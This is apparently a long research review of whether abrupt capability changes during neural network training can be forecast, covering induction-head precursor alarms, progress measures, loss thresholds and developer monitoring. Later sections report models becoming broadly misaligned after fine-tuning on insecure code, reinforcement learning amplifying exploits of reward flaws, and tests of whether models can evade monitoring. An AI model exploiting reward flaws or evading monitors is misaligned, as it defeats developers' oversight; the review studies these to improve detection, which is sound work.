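Howe also registered a prediction that previous-token heads would form in the networks that saw no repetition, causing false alarms. None formed, because a network can learn which token follows which without attending to earlier positions. In this language, the previous-token head is useful only as part of the induction circuit. The alarm therefore detects a circuit that is already growing, which helps to explain why it is so reliable here.

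### Frozen rules on new runs

Howe calibrated the interval on 15 of the 30 seeds, and it contained the event in all of the other 15. This is weaker support than it appears. An interval that extends by the largest of 15 errors has a 50% chance of containing the event in all of 15 further runs from the same group, since the largest of the 30 errors is equally likely to be in either set of 15.

The blind tests are more demanding. Howe first fixed the rule that the event comes 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, then trained ten wider networks on a less repetitive language. All ten events fell inside the interval. In a second test, with a new table of which tokens tend to follow which, nine of ten did. Neither test produced a false alarm, but each had only three blocked runs.

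The second test language, which the paper calls entirely different, came from the same generator with a new random seed, so it had new content but the same kind of structure. The samples are also so small that ten out of ten is compatible with a true coverage as low as 74%, and nine out of ten with one as low as 61%.

Howe then built a language to make the rule fail. Its next token depends on the token before the current one, so a previous-token head is useful even without repetition. In ten networks that couldn't learn induction, the rule raised a false alarm every time, between steps 650 and 4,400. A combined rule, fixed in advance, also required the first signs of copying behaviour at the same check. It raised no false alarms in those ten networks. In ten networks that did learn induction, it predicted the order of events perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

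The perfect order is puzzling, because early copying behaviour did not predict timing in the first language ($\rho = -0.03$). In the trap language, the previous-token head probably forms early in every run, so the time at which the combined rule fires must depend on the copying behaviour. The half of the rule that sets the timing may therefore differ between languages, and an observer of a new model wouldn't know which half to trust.

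Across all the experiments, the combined rule raised no false alarms in 33 blocked runs, but at 95% confidence its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 8.7%. If the event occurred in only 1 of 100 runs and the rule detected it every time, the share of alarms that were correct could be anywhere from about 10% to 100%.

### An alarm at 84% of the way

Howe varied the learning rate and the minibatch size to find out why the fixed delay of 975 steps had held through two changes of setting. Halving the learning rate made the delay 2.27 times as long, and halving the minibatch size made it 2.35 times as long. The fixed delay had held only because the earlier changes happened not to affect the speed of learning.

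The ratio of alarm time to event time was much more stable. Across 80 runs, whose event times varied threefold, the alarm fired at a median of 0.843 of the time to the event, and always between 0.739 and 0.898. Howe found this pattern after the fact, then registered a new rule that the event comes at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step. When Howe tested the rule at a new learning rate, all five events fell within that range.

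The new rule works under more conditions but is less precise. After an alarm at step 5,500, it predicts that the event will occur between steps 6,105 and 7,480. This 1,375-step window is nearly as wide as the full range of the original 30 runs. The rule is useful when the settings have changed and the new timescale is unknown, but it adds little under familiar settings.

Howe leaves the value of 0.84 unexplained and suggests that it comes from competition between patterns the network could learn. A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that a constant fraction needs no special cause. Suppose the strength of the circuit grows exponentially at a rate $r$ from a fixed start $u_0$, the alarm fires at strength $u_a$, and the event happens at $u_e$. Then

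$$\frac{t_{\text{alarm}}}{t_{\text{event}}} = \frac{\ln(u_a/u_0)/r}{\ln(u_e/u_0)/r} = \frac{\ln(u_a/u_0)}{\ln(u_e/u_0)} .$$

The rate cancels, as it did for the halfway point in the earlier plateau calculation. If the circuit starts at a millionth of the strength it has when the event occurs, a fraction of 0.843 means the alarm fires at about 11% of that strength. A lower threshold would give a smaller fraction, so 0.84 may just reflect the choice of threshold.

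The same calculation explains why a fixed delay worked across seeds. If seeds differ in the starting strength $u_0$ but not in the growth rate $r$, the time from alarm to event is $\ln(u_e/u_a)/r$ in every run. Starting the networks with smaller weights would test this, because the alarm should come later but the time from alarm to event should stay the same.

But the constant fraction is not strong evidence for exponential growth, since any process would keep the same fraction if all of it sped up or slowed down equally. The calculation also doesn't explain the effect of minibatch size. In plain gradient descent, a smaller minibatch adds noise without changing the average growth rate. With Adam, noisier gradients slow progress, but halving the minibatch should make the wait at most about 1.4 times as long.

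### A known mechanism assembling

For this kind of warning, an observer only needs to know one part of the mechanism and how to measure it. Unlike a warning based on critical slowing down, it doesn't require a stable state to weaken or the noise to stay constant. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) breaks the induction circuit into five computations, which form three interacting parts. Two of the five make up the previous-token head, so an observer can measure them before the rest of the circuit works.

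The idea goes back to work on hidden progress by Barak and colleagues. They found that in training on sparse parity, the largest change in any weight since the start of training kept growing while the error stayed flat. They proposed looking for *progress measures*, quantities computed from the state of training that predict the time to success.

They also proved a bound on how late the error itself starts to fall. In their simplified network, $k \ge 3$ input bits matter, and each is hidden among $n'$ candidates. When the error reaches 49%, barely better than guessing, the remaining fraction of the total time is at most proportional to $(n')^{1-k/2}$. For $k = 4$, a tenfold increase in $n'$ cuts this bound to a tenth. As the problem got harder, an alarm based on error would therefore come later as a fraction of the total time, much like Howe's loss threshold.

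In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found such measures by working out how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113. The network represents each number as rotations at five main frequencies and combines the rotations using trigonometric identities. At each checkpoint, the researchers removed these frequencies from the network's outputs and measured the loss on the training examples, which they called the *excluded loss*. A rise in excluded loss means the network is relying more on the general rule and less on memorized examples.

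The excluded loss started to rise at about epoch 1,400, roughly 8,000 epochs before test loss began to fall sharply. But calculating it requires frequencies read from the finished network, which an observer wouldn't have known at epoch 1,400. Nanda and colleagues also measured how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies, which doesn't require knowing them in advance, but this measure rose sharply only as test loss fell. They wrote that they had no way to predict when the change would happen.

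In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) asked only whether a network would generalise within 10,000 steps. They measured how strongly the training loss oscillated in the first 400 steps, over many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. A map of these oscillations resembled a map of final accuracy. A fair test would again compare the forecast with one based on learning rate and weight decay alone. The resemblance between the maps also doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

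### Predicting the date from the settings

For induction heads, the settings predict a great deal. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained language models with different minibatch sizes $B$ and context lengths $C$, the number of tokens in each training passage. They also included public models with up to 7 billion weights. Induction heads began to form after about

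$$U = \frac{574{,}000}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

steps, and model size made no significant difference. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 steps. Predicted and observed times, measured in tokens, had a correlation of 0.986.

Longer contexts therefore make induction heads form earlier, whereas in the simplified transformer of Muşat and colleagues they delay formation. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a longer context makes the right token harder to find, but that in natural text it also provides more tokens per step and more repeated pairs, and that these effects outweigh the added difficulty.

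This equation has the longest possible lead time because it needs no training. However, it predicts the same transition time for every seed, whereas Howe's alarm predicts the differences between seeds. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six settings with two more seeds each and found little variation. But their checkpoints were 10 million tokens apart in the relevant range, or about 610 steps in the example above, so they could easily have missed differences as small as those between Howe's seeds.

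The two studies also differ on the effect of minibatch size. The equation implies that halving it lengthens the wait by a factor of 1.29. Howe's result implies a factor of about 2.35, if the alarm fires at a constant fraction of the wait. The artificial language may explain the difference, but the difference shows that neither number can be safely applied to a new training setup.

Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on text in which they controlled how often a token A recurred and how reliably the same token B followed it again. When B followed only 10% of the time, no induction heads formed, however often A recurred. Experimenters could use this result to prevent the heads from forming while keeping repetition in the text, which would test an alarm more severely than removing the repetition.

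### Public checkpoints and the limits of the evidence

Howe also looked for the precursor in five training runs of the public Pythia models, where the heads appeared in the expected order. At step 512 (1.07 billion tokens), the previous-token score was about 0.37, while the induction score was 0.019 and copying was almost absent. At the next checkpoint, step 1,000, the induction score was 0.93. Both parts of the registered prediction failed, because the precursor led by more than Howe had predicted and a loss threshold also did better than predicted.

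The same order held in two generations of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The first had a previous-token score of 0.43 at 8 billion tokens and passed the copying threshold by 12 billion. OLMo-2 had a score of 0.22 and showed no sign of copying at 1 billion tokens, but could copy by 21 billion.

These checkpoints show the order of events, but they are too far apart to test a forecast. All five Pythia runs changed between the same two checkpoints, and Howe notes that there is only one run per configuration. *PolyPythias* provides more seeds, but the same gap between checkpoints would hide most differences in timing. One of the smallest Pythia models later lost part of the ability, as its induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36, and a forecast of when the ability first appears would not cover such a loss.

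The evidence for forecasting individual runs therefore comes from one author's experiments on two-layer networks, artificial languages and a single ability. Researchers already knew how that ability depends on a previous-token head, but they don't have similar knowledge of most abilities a developer would want to anticipate. Howe registered the predictions in a public code repository instead of with a third party. An independent group could repeat the work cheaply, since the code is public and all the training ran on one consumer graphics card.

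## Can abrupt changes in large models be forecast?

Howe knew in advance which ability the two-layer networks would gain and was able to train 30 of them. A developer of a large language model usually has neither advantage. Most of the evidence from models with billions of weights concerns which abilities a model will gain and in what order, and very little concerns whether an ability is about to appear.

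### What changes with scale

Developers usually train a large model only once per configuration. Detecting clusters across seeds, measuring fluctuation peaks and calibrating intervals all require repeated runs, so a developer would have to calibrate on smaller models. Those runs aren't exchangeable with the large model's run, and when an ability appears can differ widely between seeds even at a single model size.

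Warnings matter most for abilities that nobody has identified yet. A monitor that uses a fixed set of examples can miss such an ability, because the set may not include any examples that depend on it.

Sparse checkpoints also make forecasting harder. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* reports that language models often switch suddenly between matching surface patterns and generalising, but this looks like steady improvement to someone who looks at only a few checkpoints. Because an ability can disappear and return, a forecast of when it first appears gives developers only part of the information they need.

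Large models also go through several stages of training. *Pretraining* teaches the model to predict text, fine-tuning adapts it with a smaller set of examples, and *reinforcement learning* rewards it for successful answers. Each stage has its own data, objective and learning rate, so a baseline from one stage is of little use for predicting the next.

Finally, the models that outside researchers can follow through training are much smaller than commercial ones. Training a model with 13 billion weights on a trillion tokens takes about $8 \times 10^{22}$ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ operations, and many took far less. The gap could still be as large as a thousandfold.

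### A signal that appears by step 32

Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, looked for precursors in small transformers and then in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights. The main measure, RankMe, estimates how many directions a model's internal activity uses on a given task:

$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the strength of direction $i$ as a share of the total. Ten equally strong directions give a RankMe of 10, and a single direction gives 1.

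The small transformers had between 405,000 and 151 million weights and learned eight tasks at once, including sorting and multiplication. Billa counted a task as acquired when accuracy reached 50% and stayed at least that high for three checkpoints. In the first 200 to 1,000 steps, RankMe fell sharply on every task and then recovered. On the three hard tasks (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication), RankMe reached its lowest point before the model acquired the task in all 54 combinations of task, model size and seed.

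This perfect record is mostly a result of how Billa sorted the tasks. Billa called a task easy if models typically acquired it within 2,500 steps, and hard if they took longer. The dip always comes in the first 1,000 steps, so it will almost always precede the acquisition of a hard task. The depth of the dip didn't predict the order in which models acquired the hard tasks. The smallest model never learned to multiply two-digit numbers, and Billa left that case out when counting how often the dip came first.

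The log-probability of the correct answers on the hard tasks, a simpler measurement, also rose before the models acquired those tasks. At five model sizes, it had already completed a quarter of its eventual rise by the time RankMe reached its low point, when the models still got at most 10% of the answers right. This early rise could help with forecasting.

For Pythia, Billa chose a logical deduction task in which the model works out the order of several objects from clues. The model with 2.8 billion weights scored 0% up to step 10,000, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at step 143,000, the end of training. RankMe on this task was lowest at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000. Billa measures the lead from this recovery to the 24% score, which is about 49,000 steps.

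Much of the rise from 0% to 24% could come from learning the answer format, as in the restarted Qwen models, rather than from learning logical deduction. The standard version of the task is multiple choice with three, five or seven options, so guessing would score between 14% and 33%.

In the Pythia model with 410 million weights, RankMe also reached a low point at step 32, at 6.8 compared with 7.8 in the larger model. But the smaller model's accuracy peaked at 28% around step 100,000 and then fell to 4%. The same signal therefore preceded a lasting ability in the larger model but a weaker, temporary one in the smaller model.

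On seven standard benchmarks, RankMe also collapsed within the first 256 steps, but Billa found no precursor. Billa suggests that these tasks are easy for models of this size, which learn them too early for a gap to form. This is plausible, but it means an observer must know how hard a task is for a model to know whether to expect a warning.

A signal at step 32 could in principle predict when a much later event will happen if the signal's depth or shape varied with the event's timing. Billa's results suggest that it doesn't. At 71 of 72 checkpoints, the ranking of the seven benchmarks by RankMe was nearly the same in the models with 160 million and 2.8 billion weights ($\rho > 0.92$). Billa sees this as a reason to use small models as guides to large ones, but a pattern that hardly changes with size can't be used to predict which abilities only the larger model will gain.

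Billa's other measurement is more closely tied to the task. At each checkpoint, Billa used a simple classifier to predict the correct next token from the small transformers' internal activity. Just before the smallest model learned to copy five tokens, the model got no sequences right, while the classifier got 81% of individual tokens right. Comparing tokens with whole sequences exaggerates the gap, since 81% accuracy on each of five independent tokens would give only 35% correct sequences. The classifier also needs labelled answers, so it can only be used to test for abilities that someone has already identified.

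### A stable order of skills

If abilities always appeared in the same order, each could serve as a warning of the next. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten open models from four families, ranging from 410 million to 13 billion weights. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form, and 38 composite ones, such as doing that and then capitalising the result. They recorded when each model first exceeded a fixed accuracy on each task.

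The order was similar across models, even those trained on quite different data. Copying came first, followed by simple text operations, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning. The rank correlation between two models ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81.

An average correlation of 0.81 still leaves a lot of room for error, since a typical task among the 91 moves by about 16 places between one model and another. The team also had only about 20 checkpoints per model, so many tasks must have been dated to the same checkpoint, and they tied all the tasks a model never learned for last place. Much of the correlation could arise because the same tasks tend to be very easy or out of reach for different models.

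The result also depends on using the same accuracy threshold for every model. When the team instead defined emergence as reaching a fraction of each model's best score, the correlations dropped substantially. This makes sense because a weak model can reach most of its best score early without being able to do the task. The stable order therefore describes when models become competent, not when their performance changes fastest.

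As expected, the composite task appeared after both of its parts in 54 of 76 comparisons. It appeared before one part in 19 and before both in three. A developer who waits for both parts to appear before testing for the composite task would therefore sometimes test too late.

Liu and colleagues also predicted the learning curves of composite tasks that they had held out. For each task they averaged the model's internal activity over prompts that it answered correctly, which gives a *function vector*. They then predicted the held-out accuracy at step $t$ from the accuracies $y_t$ on the other tasks at the same step:

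$$\hat a(t) = k^{\top}(K + \lambda I)^{-1}\,y_t .$$

Here $K$ contains the similarities between the other tasks' function vectors, $k$ contains their similarities to the held-out task, and $\lambda$ is a constant that prevents overfitting. The prediction is in effect a weighted combination of similar tasks' curves. Depending on the model, it explained 68% to 84% of the variance, with average errors of 7 to 20 percentage points.

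This shows that similar tasks develop together, but it isn't yet a forecast, because the formula estimates the held-out result at step $t$ from the other tasks' results at the same step. It also needs a function vector from prompts that the model gets right, so some version of the model must already be able to do the task. A forecast would take the vectors from an earlier or smaller model, fix the weights of the combination, and predict a new model's curve before training begins. The stable order gives some reason to think this could work.

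### Pretraining loss as a scale

Developers can predict a large model's pretraining loss well, so a reliable link between loss and abilities would help them forecast those abilities. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* found such a link for some tasks. On these tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, which was the same for each task. The pattern remained with continuous metrics.

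In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposes loss, also called log-perplexity, as a common measure for comparing developers' models and setting shared safety standards (Pachocki, 2026). Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each correct next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A loss of 0.91 therefore corresponds to a typical probability of 40%, and 0.76 to 47%.

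According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and links a loss of about 0.76 to groundbreaking results in mathematics. It expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then. 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model from November. At the recent pace, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after that model and 0.68 four months after it.

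Forecasting a model's loss is much easier than forecasting what the model will be able to do at that loss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who objects that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's forecast gives a range of losses but no specific ability. Almost any impressive result in that range would seem to confirm it, so nobody could score it the way Howe scored alarms.

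The measurements have problems too. OpenAI calculates the loss on its own code. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that the held-out dataset is small and that a change in how the models split text into tokens could distort comparisons with the oldest models. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artifact of the measurement.

### What loss leaves out

The pretraining loss can't reflect what a model learns from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The table shows figures that 机器之心 reports for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

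| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 has almost the same loss as GPT-4o but scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of this gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but only the third-highest score. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's own scale, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

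Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, modeled the capability scores of 19 open models released between January 2025 and July 2026 as a function of loss and release date, which together explained 90% of the variance. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models improved overall. A loss threshold for an ability would therefore go out of date quickly as post-training improves.

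Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. As 机器之心 summarises them, loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, developers could make it look worse with almost no downside, and a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. The second drawback also matters for forecasting, because choices such as how fast the learning rate falls at the end of training can change the loss without changing what the finished product can do.

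### From a loss to a date

Loss is much better suited to predicting how capable a developer's next model will be than to predicting whether a model in training is about to gain an ability. Comparisons of finished models average over many abilities, and an error of a few points on a capability index is tolerable. To give a warning during a run, the developer has to estimate the training step at which the loss will reach a threshold.

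Small errors in the loss threshold cause large errors in the predicted time, because loss falls slowly late in training. Suppose the part of the loss that training can still remove is 0.3 at the expected threshold and shrinks in proportion to $t^{-0.3}$. If the true threshold is 0.01 lower than expected, the ability appears 12% later. If it is 0.05 lower, the ability appears 84% later. In a three-month run, the forecast date is still useful with a 12% delay but not with an 84% delay.

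Randomness in when an ability appears adds to this error. Two runs with the same loss curve can gain an ability at different steps, but a forecast based only on that curve would predict the same step for both.

### Sudden changes during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in ways that aren't obvious from its training data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Hennick and Corlouer used this effect, called emergent misalignment, as one of their test cases.

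Later that year, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the effect by training only one pair of vectors added to a model. The direction of the vectors changed abruptly during training, and the team linked this to an abrupt change in the model's behaviour. Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch found that the change in behaviour came after the size of the gradient peaked.

That delay could provide a warning, since developers already record gradient size. But gradients also peak for harmless reasons, such as a new data format. A monitor could be tested against a control from Betley and colleagues' experiments, in which the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class, and the same kind of code didn't make the model broadly misaligned. If the monitor fires equally with and without that request, it detects fine-tuning on insecure code but can't be used to predict misalignment.

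An abrupt change in behaviour during fine-tuning on harmful data isn't enough to establish a phase transition. Researchers could test whether the final behaviour jumps at a critical share of harmful examples by training many seeds at each of several shares until behaviour stops changing, then checking whether the results form two clusters and show hysteresis. Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, so it is probably the most practical setting for testing the methods from small networks on a large model.

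The best warning results so far also come from fine-tuning. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor raised an alarm at or before the change in behaviour in most of the dangerous runs. It tracks traits its designers chose in advance, so it can detect bad behaviour they didn't name only to the extent that different kinds of bad behaviour share the same internal directions.

### Jumps during reinforcement learning

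Yiyou Sun and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained with reinforcement learning on certain families of programming problems got almost no reward for a long period and then climbed abruptly to near-perfect accuracy. The team used aids such as rewards for partial success, because a model that never succeeds otherwise gets no reward to learn from.

A simple model shows why such jumps are to be expected. Let $p$ be the probability that the model solves a problem in one attempt, and let $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ be its log-odds. The basic form of reinforcement learning raises $z$ at a rate proportional to how much $p$ depends on it, which is $p(1-p)$. This gives

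$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2(1-p)^2 .$$

If $p$ starts at 0.1%, it reaches 1% at $t \approx 905$, 10% at $t \approx 1{,}000$ and 50% at $t \approx 1{,}013$. Learning from successes makes further successes more likely, so almost all the visible improvement comes at the end. As on the plateau of the two-layer network, no stable state disappears.

While $p$ is small, $1/p$ falls in a nearly straight line, so an observer could extend that line to zero to estimate when the jump will come. But such a small $p$ is hard to measure. Halfway through the wait, it has only doubled, to about 0.2%. Ten thousand attempts would give about 10 successes at the start and 20 at the halfway point, a difference of less than two standard errors. By the time $p$ reaches 1%, a few hundred attempts are enough to measure it, but about 90% of the wait is over.

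Real training differs from this model in several ways. Many methods divide each reward by the spread of rewards within a group of attempts, which speeds up early learning. With this change, $p$ reaches 1% after 69% of the wait in the same calculation. Chance also matters more. With eight attempts per group and $p$ at 0.1%, more than 99% of groups contain no success, so the timing of the jump depends partly on a few lucky attempts. Practice on other problems can also raise $p$, which makes the jump come earlier than the straight line predicts.

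In one respect, abrupt changes are easier to forecast in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. Reinforcement learning already requires many attempts at each problem, so developers can record the success rate on every problem with almost no extra work and look for problems where the rate has started to rise.

The same process can teach a model to exploit a mistake in the scoring, because an exploit that earns a reward becomes more probable. Nobody counts the attempts if nobody has thought of the exploit. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and that a reward flaw in even one of them can amplify misaligned behaviour. An average score across all environments would hardly show this.

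### What developers measure

Developers discuss loss more openly than any other measurement. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, quotes them as saying that they can predict test loss and that their best held-out data is the company's internal code. They joke that a model "is its monorepo loss", meaning its loss on that code.

For other abilities, developers mostly rely on tests of particular checkpoints. According to 机器之心, Anthropic proposes keeping loss as an early-warning tool and adding capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies and test unreleased models. Anthropic also supports waiting a number of days after training a new internal model before using it for AI research, to leave time for safety tests.

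The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a technical report on assessing models for dangerous abilities. It covers when to test during development, how to identify the training runs that need closer study, and which indicators could give early warning.

No large developer appears to have reported using slower recovery, losses on different examples changing together, the LLC or a known precursor to predict an ability during a production run. Developers may do so privately, but outsiders have no basis for trusting these signals without published results that include false alarms and misses.

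### When a warning would help

Monitoring is most useful for deciding when to test a model. Most of the signals take little compute, and a false alarm leads only to an extra evaluation and perhaps some additional checkpoints. If each evaluation took 0.1% of the training compute, 20 false alarms would add 2% to the compute used for the run. A signal too unreliable to justify stopping a run could therefore still help developers decide when to test. Monitoring would also build up the records that forecasters need, provided that developers write down each prediction in advance and keep the records of runs in which no abrupt change occurred.

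Treating the absence of an alarm as reassurance is much riskier. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a dangerous ability will appear during a run, and that a monitor detects the ability in half of the runs where it appears and raises a false alarm in 5% of the runs where it doesn't. If the monitor raises no alarm, the chance falls only to 5.5%. For an ability that nobody has named, the detection rate is unknown and may be close to zero, so the absence of an alarm should barely change the estimate.

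A developer who relied on the monitor might test less often, and would then lose the most direct evidence available. Tests at fixed intervals don't depend on a theory of how abilities form. They can miss abilities that the testers didn't think of or that appear only after later training, but a monitor designed around known abilities would miss those too.
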